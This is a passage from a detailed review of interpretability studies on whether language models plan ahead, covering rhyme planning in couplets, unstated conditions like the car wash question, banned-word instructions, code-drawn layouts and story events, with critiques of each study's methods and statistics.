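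A simpler explanation might be that the direction for "accountant" happens to overlap with the output direction for "an", and so raises it without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all other features, which left only the direct effect. Most of the benefit disappeared, so most of the influence must pass through other features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also chose between "is" and "are" to match a coming number, as in "Now there is 1", which is much less plausible as a single unit. Both tasks require the model to anticipate only one word beyond the next, the shortest distance that can count as planning under this definition.

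### Qwen looks back near the end of the line

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each Qwen3 model complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

The model's features suggest that it mostly improvises, with little sign of planning through much of the second line. As the end of that line approaches, features that detect the end of a line of verse make the model attend back to the end of the first line. It copies the rhyme sound from there, then chooses a word that fits.

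To test both conditions, the researchers multiplied the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features affect a word several tokens later.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each line and asked the model to fill it in again, still under the intervention. If the altered line had been leading towards the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often from the altered line than from the original one. It found the rhyme about equally often from both, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is little backward planning. The test may miss a weak effect, because the intervention pushes towards the new rhyme in both cases and could hide a small difference between the lines.

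Without the intervention, the altered lines led back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The difference looks like some backward planning, but the figure for the original lines is inflated because the researchers kept only couplets in which the original line rhymed.

In a few of the 14B model's couplets, though, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active shortly before the word and seemed to prepare a phrase such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word. The results depended on the strength of the intervention.

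### A stricter test for Gemma 2 2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, classify individual features as planning or improvisation. To count as planning, a feature must have a specific later word among the tokens it promotes most. Subtracting the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. A feature that has an effect only just before the word appears counts as improvisation. The researchers make no classification if the word is already in the prompt or if subtracting the feature produces nonsense.

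They gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the model combined the sound of "it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Both models completed the couplet, but only Claude showed signs of having chosen the last word in advance.

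The same Gemma model did pass the test for planning on some programming problems. One required sorting a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for "1", the index of that element, was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and left out the rule. On other problems the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

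The requirement to point to a specific word is strict for poetry, because a model could prepare for any word that ends in "-it" without having chosen one. Features like Qwen's, which represent a vowel or a final consonant, might not rank the eventual word near the top, so the test could miss this kind of preparation.

### Steering 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used methods that need no transcoder, so they could test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and computed a steering vector for each of 20 pairs of groups, using 85 first lines per group. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme.

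Steering at the last word worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Success at the last word is weak evidence of planning by itself. Changing the representation of "brick" in an early layer is much like changing the prompt, and an improvising model that looks back when it reaches the end of the line would also find the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between.

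The test removes the last word from a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and deletes the first line, which ended in "brick". The model then has to supply the last word with no sign that it should rhyme. If it still chooses words like "trick" unusually often, the rest of the line must lead to that rhyme. This line does so only weakly, since many readers would probably guess "storm". In all models, the chosen word fit the original rhyme more often than it fit other rhymes by chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to theirs.

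Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Their test does detect an influence of the first line on the second, but this influence may not always be the rhyme. "Night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound. A second line about darkness could lead to "night" because it continues the topic of the first, and a steering vector averaged over such lines could carry the topic too. Comparing with other rhyme groups doesn't remove this effect. Repeating the test with rhyming words that have nothing else in common would help separate rhyme from topic.

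The team also examined how information about the rhyme reaches the second line in Gemma 2 9B. Each layer's attention, which moves information between positions, consists of several heads that work in parallel. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, read from the end of the first line throughout the second. In one couplet, steering at the line break raised the logit difference between two continuations from −2.6 to 5.48. Copying only the steered outputs of these two heads into an unsteered run raised it to 4.61, reproducing 89% of the effect. In the other three couplets, the two heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the effect.

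### Readable in many models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separate two claims that people tend to merge when they say a model has a "plan". A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there much better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its hidden state makes the model switch to another rhyme. They tested both claims on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

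The first test used ordinary text to measure how far ahead linear probes can predict tokens. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word comes eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately than probes predicted tokens eight ahead in ordinary text.

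Within couplets, they compared the probe at the line break with one at the first token of the second line. If hidden states simply accumulated information about the rhyme, the later probe should do at least as well. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break was clearly better. Across the Gemma models, its advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

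Ordinary text is a rather easy baseline to beat here, because it contains no word that signals what will come eight tokens later. In a couplet, if the first line ends in "fright", "night" is a good guess for the end of the second. A probe at the line break could read "fright" from the hidden state and learn which word the model usually pairs with it. Ma and Rui acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the line break may contain information about the rhyme merely because it attends to the previous word. A text baseline that predicts the rhyme from only the last word of the first line would show how much the probe adds.

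### Used at the line break in one model

For the causal test, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds:

- doom and dread
- bliss and joy
- dark and night
- grief and pain
- fright and fear

This choice largely solves the problem of topic, because if the rhyme changes when "fright" becomes "fear", the change in meaning is unlikely to be the reason. The prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Ma and Rui patched hidden states from one prompt into its partner and checked which of the two words the completed line rhymed with. In one successful case, the prompt contained "fright", but the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

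The table gives the percentage of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Replacing the state at the line break has a strong effect on the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example of the difference between a plan that a probe can read and one that the model uses. The probe at its line break has a definite advantage, but replacing the state there never changed the rhyme.

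When the researchers replaced one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers and lost its influence around layer 30. The line break took over at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines switched. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the line break had almost no effect in any layer.

The 95% interval for that 63% is wide, from 48 to 78%, because there are only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and the pairs gave rates between 40 and 90%. Ma and Rui rightly resampled whole pairs instead of treating the 100 completions as independent, but five pairs can form only 126 different resamples, so even this interval is rough. The size of the effect in Gemma 3 27B is therefore uncertain, though there is little doubt that it exists. Between layers 30 and 40, steering vectors computed from 1,000 prompts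 switched 85 to 95% of lines. Maar and colleagues had also found the effect in this model with different prompts.

### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads in Gemma 3 27B that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word, and replaced the outputs of several at once. Replacing up to three heads still had almost no effect, but replacing the top five made 46% of lines switch, about three quarters of the 63% that switched when they replaced the whole state at the best layer.

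This experiment doesn't show where the heads got their information. By layer 28, the difference between "fright" and "fear" may have spread to the comma and the line break, and a head could have read it there. Path patching restricts the intervention to one route, in this case from the last word through the chosen heads to the line break. It takes two stages:

1. Run the prompt with "fright", but replace the hidden state at that word with the one for "fear". Record what each chosen head now outputs at the line break.
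2. Run the original prompt again without changing the word. At the line break, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the recorded ones.

In the second run, everything except those head outputs starts from "fright", so any switch to the other rhyme must come through them. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads switched 57% of lines, which is 90% of the reference figure. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads, or of MLPs at the line break, had no effect.

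Path patching had a larger effect than the simpler replacement (57% compared with 46%), although it transfers less information. With five pairs of prompts, this difference may be noise. The effect also fell to 32% when the researchers used the top 15 heads, so adding heads can interfere with the switch. There is good evidence that these five heads carry the rhyme, but the 90% figure is not a precise measure of how much of it they carry.

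The five heads in Gemma 3 27B carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. The heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B perform a later step, carrying it from the end of the first line to the second line.

### What a null result at the line break leaves open

In most models, replacing the state at the line break doesn't change the rhyme, but these models may still have a plan.

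The plan could be at another position. Replacing the last word's state changes the rhyme in most of the models, which is equally consistent with the model preparing a rhyme at that word and with it looking the word up when the line ends. The plan could also form later. Qwen's "in the night" features become active only partway through the second line, so an intervention before the line begins would miss them.

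A plan might also be spread over several positions, none of which is enough to change the rhyme by itself. In the attention head experiment, replacing any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing five together had a large one. Ma and Rui tested positions one at a time, so they could have missed a plan that was spread over several.

When a researcher changes only the state at the line break, the model can still attend to the first line's unaltered last word, and may follow that word if the two indicate different rhymes. Maar and colleagues found this redundancy in Gemma 3 27B. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked attention to both tokens. It still planned well when they blocked attention to just one, though its lines led to the rhyme most reliably with neither blocked. So the line break can control the rhyme in this model without being necessary for it. A researcher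 could test Qwen and Llama similarly by blocking attention from the second line to the first line's last word and then replacing the state at the line break.

### Small models that decide at the last moment

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude experiment in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using public transcoders. He uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer in its early layers, passes it on through attention heads and never corrects it.

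The prompts were four-line poems that lacked only the final word. One ended with "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and "out" and added one for "around", repeating this intervention at each token. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the last token of the prompt, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was at any other token.

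The first version of the paper called that last token the planning site and presented the result as a replication. But the last token comes immediately before the rhyme word, so the intervention changes only the next prediction, where one would expect an effect in a model that improvises. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin corrects the claim, writing that the effect occurs at a single position, as in Claude, but not the same one, and that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

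The paper also compares its 70% with the 70% from Claude, but the two figures measure different things. In Claude, 70% of lines ended in the injected word. In Gemma, the 70% is the share of cases (95 of 136) in which the injected word's probability was highest at the last position, even if it was still low. That probability reached 0.1 in only nine of them.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a more thorough test on open models, with seven combinations of model and transcoder settings and eight intervention strengths. No intervention at any line break changed the probability of the target word. The intervention worked only at the last token, where the features it suppressed and added were also inactive. Lindsey and colleagues had suppressed features that were active at the line break in Claude, but this intervention added and subtracted directions that the model was not using. It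 therefore showed that an intervention can push the model towards a word at the last token, but didn't test whether the model had a plan that could be suppressed.

### Six interventions that failed

Before using transcoder features in this way, Jacopin tried six other interventions on Gemma 2 2B, and none made the target rhyme the model's top prediction. They included adding features chosen by their activation or similarity to the target word, holding features fixed across several layers, adding contrastive vectors, and replacing the state with one from another poem. The contrastive method did work on facts, where it changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%.

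The first version presented this as evidence that only transcoders can reveal planning. Jacopin attributes it to more ordinary problems. The six tests measured whether the target became the most likely word, which hides large increases from a very low starting point. The original rhyme was about 25 logits ahead of the target, and none of the methods suppressed it before adding the new one. On one prompt, suppressing the original rhyme and adding a feature changed the attention heads' behaviour 13 times as much as adding the feature alone.

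The failure of state replacement is odd. In the last layer, a copied state must reproduce the other poem's prediction exactly, because the model computes its logits from that state alone. The replacement must therefore have been in earlier layers, or the other poems' own top predictions were not the target words. In either case, we can infer little from the failure about whether the hidden state contains the rhyme. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with simple steering vectors at the end of the first line, so the revised paper limits its conclusion to the six methods tested.

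### How far the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the studies are compared by position and by definition.

| Study | Models | Where interventions change the rhyme | What counts as planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Features for the final word also shape the line |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line, in the larger models | One representation causes the word and a context that suits it |
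| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Just before the rhyme word | A feature for a specific word changes the tokens before it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word in all, line break in two sizes of Gemma | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads to it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word in most, line break in Gemma 3 27B | Replacing a state redirects the rhyme |
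| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Just before the rhyme word | Early layers commit and later ones don't correct |

Nainani and colleagues and Jacopin both found that in Gemma 2 2B, features for a rhyme word have an effect only immediately before that word. Nainani and colleagues call the model's behaviour improvisation, while Jacopin calls it early commitment, using "early" to refer to layers, not to words.

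The disagreement over whether planning is "universal" or only "emerges with scale" is mostly about definitions. Maar and colleagues count any measurable tendency of the line to lead to its rhyme as planning, and they find it in every model. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the altered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does, and they find little evidence of this in the same Qwen3 family. One test also removes the first line from the model's context, while the other keeps it and continues the intervention. Running both tests on the same lines would show how much of the disagreement remains.

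Position accounts for another part. In nearly all the open models, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme, which is consistent with improvisation. An effect at the line break is more informative, because the model has to move information about the rhyme there before the second line begins. The studies agree that this happens in Gemma 3 27B and not in most other open models. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the much larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't show the effect and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Something about the Gemma models' architecture or training may be responsible, but nobody has identified it.

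Claude is still the only model in which researchers have suppressed features for a specific planned word at the line break and seen the whole second line change to suit another word. Even in Claude, the role of the first line's last word is unclear. Lindsey and colleagues applied their intervention at every token, but they used features for whole words such as "rabbit". The first line's last word probably carries the rhyme as a sound, so changing the sound features there might also change the second line.

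## Testing other constraints: instructions, unstated conditions and layouts

Other constraints are harder to test than rhyme. The right answer to a question may depend on an unstated condition, an instruction may forbid the most natural word, and a request for a picture or a story leaves most of the result open. In all of these cases, researchers have both read information from the model and intervened, but the intervention doesn't always act on what they read.

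### The car wash question

One widely shared test question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there too. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studies 100 everyday questions like this one, in which an obvious cue, such as the short distance, suggests an answer that an unstated condition rules out.

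They wrote every question in four versions. The wordings below illustrate the versions for the car wash.

| Version | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The condition applies but is unstated | "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" |
| Removed | The same cue, but the condition no longer applies | "I want to pay a bill at the car wash. It is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" |
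| Explicit | Active plus a sentence stating the condition | "The car has to be at the car wash." |
| Salience control | Active plus a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place | "The car wash has a blue sign outside." |

Driving is the right answer in every version except Removed, so that version exposes models that recommend driving by default. Llama-4, for example, was right on 79.2% of Active questions but only 50.5% of Removed ones. Seven of the 14 models did more than 10 percentage points better on Active questions, two did more than 10 points worse, and five did about equally well on both.

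Li and colleagues ran their internal tests on two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-14B answered 76.2% of Active questions and 76.5% of Removed ones correctly, and GPT-OSS-20B answered 76.5% and 86.8% correctly. Stating the condition raised accuracy to about 94% in both models. Adding the neutral sentence instead lowered it to 69.4%, so the improvement came from the meaning of the added sentence rather than from having more text.

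### Four tests

A model that advises walking may not represent the condition, or may represent it without using it. Li and colleagues propose four tests to distinguish these cases. They train a linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last prompt token and use the most accurate one, which is at layer 27 in Qwen and layer 20 in GPT-OSS. They keep all versions of a question in the same fold, so the probe can't succeed by relying on features of a question in its training data.

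Two of the tests also use the model's preference for the right answer, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting answer. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 2.7.

| Test | Measure | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probe accuracy in telling Active from Removed | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
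| Symmetry | Gap between the probe's accuracy on Active and on Removed | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's score and the preference for the right answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, Active | Change in preference after copying in the state from Explicit | Above +1.0 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, Removed | The same change in a Removed question | Between −1.0 and +1.0 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

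A change of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds by about 590. The same kind of intervention had practically no effect on GPT-OSS.

Li and colleagues define a "conditional activation bottleneck" as passing the knowledge, symmetry and repair tests but failing the routing test. Qwen fits this definition. GPT-OSS doesn't, because it also fails repair, yet the paper describes it as the textbook case of a routing failure. Without a successful repair, there is no evidence that the model can use the information in the repaired state at all. The failed repair could mean that GPT-OSS has a worse routing problem, but the probe may instead be reading something irrelevant to the answer.

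The paper also attributes the habit of recommending the cautious answer to a strong prior combined with intact routing. None of the seven models with that habit went through the internal tests, so this explanation rests on their answers alone.

### Does the probe read the condition or the wording?

Removing the condition requires changing the text, so the Active and Removed versions of the car wash question differ in wording as well as logic. If the edits follow a pattern across the 100 questions, a probe can learn that pattern. Li and colleagues report no text baseline to compare with the 94.5% accuracy.

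The results for individual layers make this concern more serious. In GPT-OSS, the probe reaches 82.0% at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, close to its maximum of 88.0%. It seems unlikely that four layers are enough to work out that washing a car requires the car, so much of what the probe detects is probably simpler than that inference. Qwen's results look more promising because accuracy rises from 81.5% at layer 4 to 94.5% at layer 27. The middle layers make the two versions easier to tell apart, but they may do so only by summarizing the wording better.

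The symmetry test doesn't help much here, because a probe trained on equal numbers of Active and Removed questions will tend to make similar numbers of mistakes on both, whatever it reads. A more useful check would be to apply the trained probe to the Explicit and salience control versions. Both contain a new sentence, but the condition still applies, so a probe that reads the condition should classify them as Active.

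### A routing score that perfect use could fail

The routing test is meant to measure whether the model's answer depends on what the probe reads. But the right answer changes between versions, and this can hide the dependence.

Suppose a model uses the condition perfectly. It prefers driving by 3 nats on the Active question and walking by 3 nats on the Removed question. The probe's score is high on the first and low on the second, but the preference for the right answer is +3 nats on both. The correlation between the score and this preference is therefore zero across the two questions, although the condition determines the answer.

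Qwen's average preference before any intervention was positive for both versions (+1.40 for Active and +1.66 for Removed), which suggests that "right" means the right answer for each version. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they combined the two versions when they calculated the correlation. If they did, a low correlation is no evidence of a routing failure. Measuring the preference for driving over walking in both versions would avoid the problem.

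The GPT-OSS result is also closer to the threshold than Li and colleagues suggest. They describe the model's highest correlation in any layer as below 0.30, but it was 0.302.

### What the copied state carries

The repair test patches the whole hidden state at the last prompt token from the Explicit version into the Active one. The model generates the first token of its answer from that position, so by layer 27 the state may already favor "drive", and copying it could transfer the answer instead of the condition.

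The Removed questions partly test whether the copied state contains only "drive". If it did, it should also push the model towards driving on these questions, where walking is right. The preference for the right answer fell by only 0.84 nats, compared with a rise of 6.38 on Active questions. This small effect suggests that later layers combine the copied state with information from the rest of the prompt, which they can still access.

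This is decent evidence against a simple transfer of the answer, but the averages may hide questions that moved in opposite directions. A stricter control would take the donor state from an unrelated question whose unstated condition favours a different kind of answer. That state might still help if it encodes that a condition applies, but it should not help if it encodes "drive". Li and colleagues mention a control with shuffled donors but report no results from it.

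A successful repair also doesn't show that the model had inferred the condition from the Active prompt. The donor prompt includes a sentence stating the condition and the Active prompt doesn't, so the patch shows that Qwen can act on a state that includes the stated condition. To test whether the model had inferred the condition but not used it, a researcher could strengthen the part of the original Active state that the probe reads.

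The average also doesn't measure how many mistakes the patch corrected, because Li and colleagues applied it to all 100 questions, and Qwen already answered most of them correctly. Using only the questions Qwen got wrong would measure more clearly how well the patch corrects mistakes.

### Why GPT-OSS may not have moved

The null result for GPT-OSS is surprising because the Explicit version does affect its answers. Stating the condition raises its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%. By layer 20 of 24, the model has nearly finished processing the last prompt token. If that token determined the answer, replacing its state there should have changed the preference.

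A possible explanation is that GPT-OSS settles the question during the reasoning it normally writes before answering. On Removed questions, it answers correctly 86.8% of the time, but its average preference at the end of the prompt, before the intervention, is only +0.05 nats, or almost even odds. Comparing "walk" and "drive" at that point may therefore be too early to capture the model's eventual answer.

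Li and colleagues suggest instead that patching a single layer may be too weak, and that patching several might succeed. Measuring the final answer after the model has reasoned from the patched state would test both explanations. Until someone runs that test, the result shows only that this state doesn't control this measurement, not that the model fails to use information it encodes.

### Asking the model to think about the condition

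Li and colleagues also tried to improve the answers by prompting ten models to reason step by step, list preconditions, break down the goal or consider what would happen if a key object were absent. Accuracy changed by −8 to +11 points on Active questions and fell by 28 to 65 points on Removed questions. The models mentioned the condition in 84 to 96% of their responses, including many where it didn't apply, and then gave the cautious answer.

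A related experiment gives reason to doubt the size of this effect. Li and colleagues gave four reasoning models budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens and found that accuracy on Removed questions never exceeded 22%. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, has no budget setting, so changing the budget could not affect it. Yet its accuracy on Removed questions was only 17 to 20%, compared with 76.4% in the main experiment. Something else, such as the prompt or the scoring, probably changed between the experiments. The same table lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible. The results with different prompts show a similarly large drop on Removed questions, so they need checking too.

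### "Do not say Paris"

An explicit instruction puts the constraint in the prompt, so the model could have known it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why models still break one of the simplest instructions, a ban on a single word. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", once as written and once with an instruction not to use that word.

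The baseline is the model's probability of giving the forbidden answer when nothing forbids it. Rana calls this semantic pressure, or *P*₀. To calculate it, Rana multiplies the probability of each way of writing the word, with or without capitals, by the probability that the word ends there, then adds the results. This keeps "Parisian" from being counted as "Paris".

Violations became more common as the pressure rose, from 5% of samples when *P*₀ was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve is

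P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

which gives 5% at *P*₀ = 0 and 45% at *P*₀ = 1. The curve fits the averages well, but individual prompts vary a great deal around it. Anyone who trains a probe to predict violations of this kind should compare it with *P*₀, which requires no training and only one extra run without the instruction.

Even at the same high pressure, the instruction works on some prompts and fails on others. When *P*₀ was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because Rana counts a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer contains the word. At low pressure, however, the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 in the failures, so naming a word can evidently make a model more likely to produce it.

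That happened in only 27% of all failures and in 13% of successes. Another 40% of failures showed some suppression but not enough, and the rest showed little change.

Rana also tested a popular explanation, that the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not". This happened in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so the 90% figure is not evidence that it causes failures. The first version of the paper did not include the comparison with successes. It also reported patching results from a faulty procedure, in which each patch ran on saved computations that earlier patches had already changed. Rana corrected these and other errors and repeated all the experiments.

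### Where the ban takes effect

Rana used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer as if the computation stopped there, to track the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The probability stays near zero until about layer 22. When the instruction is present, it then rises in both successes and failures, but in successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls, while in failures it keeps rising.

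To test what causes the difference, Rana ran each prompt with the instruction and replaced the state at the last prompt token with the state from the run without the instruction. The table shows the resulting change in the forbidden word's probability for 125 successes and 125 failures.

| Layers | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
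| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its state necessarily reproduces the answer from the run without the instruction. The +0.38 therefore measures only how much the instruction had lowered the word's probability in these successes.

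When the model complied, replacing the state at layer 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, so more than four fifths of the suppression remained. The last two layers must have suppressed the word again, using information from the instruction that was still available elsewhere in the prompt. The logit lens also shows the probability falling only after layer 25. So even if a probe found the ban in the layer-25 state, compliance mostly doesn't depend on that state.

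Rana concludes that the late layers carry the instruction's effect in opposite directions for successes and failures. The negative numbers for failures depend partly on his choice of sample. He spread the 250 prompts evenly over five levels of pressure, but 70% of failures occur at the highest level. At that level, the instruction lowers the word's probability by 0.19 on average, so undoing it at layer 27 should raise the probability by about as much. In a typical failure, the instruction lowers the probability too little, and the patching sample overrepresents the cases where the instruction raises it.

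The test also locates an instruction's effect only on the choice of the next word, so it can't show whether a model prepares to avoid a word that would come up several sentences later.

### A picture before the code

A model that draws a picture in code has many more choices to make. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked eight models trained only on text and code to write programs that draw on a 24-by-24 pixel grid. A prompt such as "A yellow sun with eight radiating rays on a blue background, centred" specifies part of the layout and leaves the rest to the model.

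The models could write the necessary code. When the prompt gave every shape's position, size and colour, 98.1% of attempts passed a test of geometric accuracy. Differences in how well they drew from looser descriptions therefore came more from composing the picture than from programming.

Nedungadi and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could predict the layout from the states at the prompt, before the model had written any code. They divided the canvas into 36 squares and had the probe predict how often the model would draw in each square across its attempts. They had first tried to predict a single drawing, but an open prompt leaves too much of any one drawing to chance.

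The text baseline predicted layout from the words of the prompt, giving more weight to rare words. Across the eight models, the probes explained between 13 and 21 percentage points more of the variation in layout than the baseline did. When the researchers shuffled the states between prompts, the probes explained almost none of the variation.

Nedungadi and colleagues tested whether each model plans its own layout, as the results so far suggest, by splitting the target into two parts for two strong models. The shared part is the average layout that the other seven models drew for the prompt, and the specific part is how the model's own layout differed from that average. The table gives the percentage of variation that each predictor explained. A negative value means the predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

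| Model | Part of the layout | Text baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | Model's own layout | 12.1 | 31.8 |
| GLM-4 32B | Shared with other models | 28.9 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4 32B | Specific to the model | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Model's own layout | 8.5 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Shared with other models | 29.3 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Specific to the model | −2.9 | −0.5 |

The probe is better at predicting what other models would draw than what the model itself will draw, and it predicts almost nothing specific to the model. It seems to detect what the prompt implies, such as a disc in the centre for the sun, better than a simple count of words does. A probe on one model's states also predicted the other models' layouts nearly as well as that model's own. These comparisons are worth repeating in other studies of open choices, because beating a text baseline wasn't enough here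 to show that the model had made a choice.

The specific part was consistent enough to predict: when the researchers split each model's attempts in half, one half predicted the other well. They conclude that the information is missing from the states. That is likely but not certain, because a linear probe had only about 145 prompts to learn from. A model's individual habits may be subtle or nonlinear, and either would make them hard to find with so little data.

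### Moving a shape while the model draws

Nedungadi and colleagues also ran an intervention, on the code rather than the hidden states. They stopped each program after its first drawing command and added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with new coordinates that moved the shape to a place the original drawing left empty. The model then continued the program from there.

The effect was clearest when the unchanged command completed the picture. GLM-4 32B continued drawing in 43.8% of cases after the unchanged command and in 84.6% after the moved one. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 2.5% and 41.2%. Smaller shifts had smaller effects. The models therefore respond to where the shapes are, not only to how many commands they have written.

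Nedungadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models build the picture step by step and don't just carry out a fixed plan, but the result doesn't clearly favour that view. By their reasoning, a model with a plan should treat a moved shape as an error to correct, while a model without one should treat it like the original. The models did treat the moved shape differently from the original. If they were correcting an error, they should also have filled in the place where the shape was supposed to be. Gemma did so slightly more often than after the unchanged command, but GLM did not.

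A model without a plan could also continue drawing because it compares the code with the prompt and detects that the sun has no disc in the middle. The experiment can't distinguish this from planning because it never changes the hidden states in which the probe found the layout. Nedungadi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest activation patching as the next step. Researchers could swap the hidden states between the prompts "a red circle on the left" and "a red circle on the right", then check which side the model draws the circle on.

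### What happens next in a story

Researchers can use stories to measure how far ahead the readable information extends. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 important events and labelled each as changing one or more of a character's thoughts or feelings, the relations between characters, and the world of the story. Three people checked a sample of 30 stories, and 91.9% of the events were accepted by at least two of the three.

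Every story began with the same prompt, "Write a long story", so the state before the first token was identical for all stories by a given model and couldn't predict how they would differ. Jung and colleagues instead trained linear probes on the state at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. Events were about 344 characters apart on average, so even the next one was usually a few sentences away.

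They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks events with a given label above those without it. A predictor that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the share of events with the label. The probes did significantly better than this baseline for at least four events ahead in every model.

The text baselines used a commercial embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to represent everything written so far. The probes beat both baselines only for the next event, as the following table shows.

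| Model | Probe, next event | Gain over constant guess | Gain over better text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

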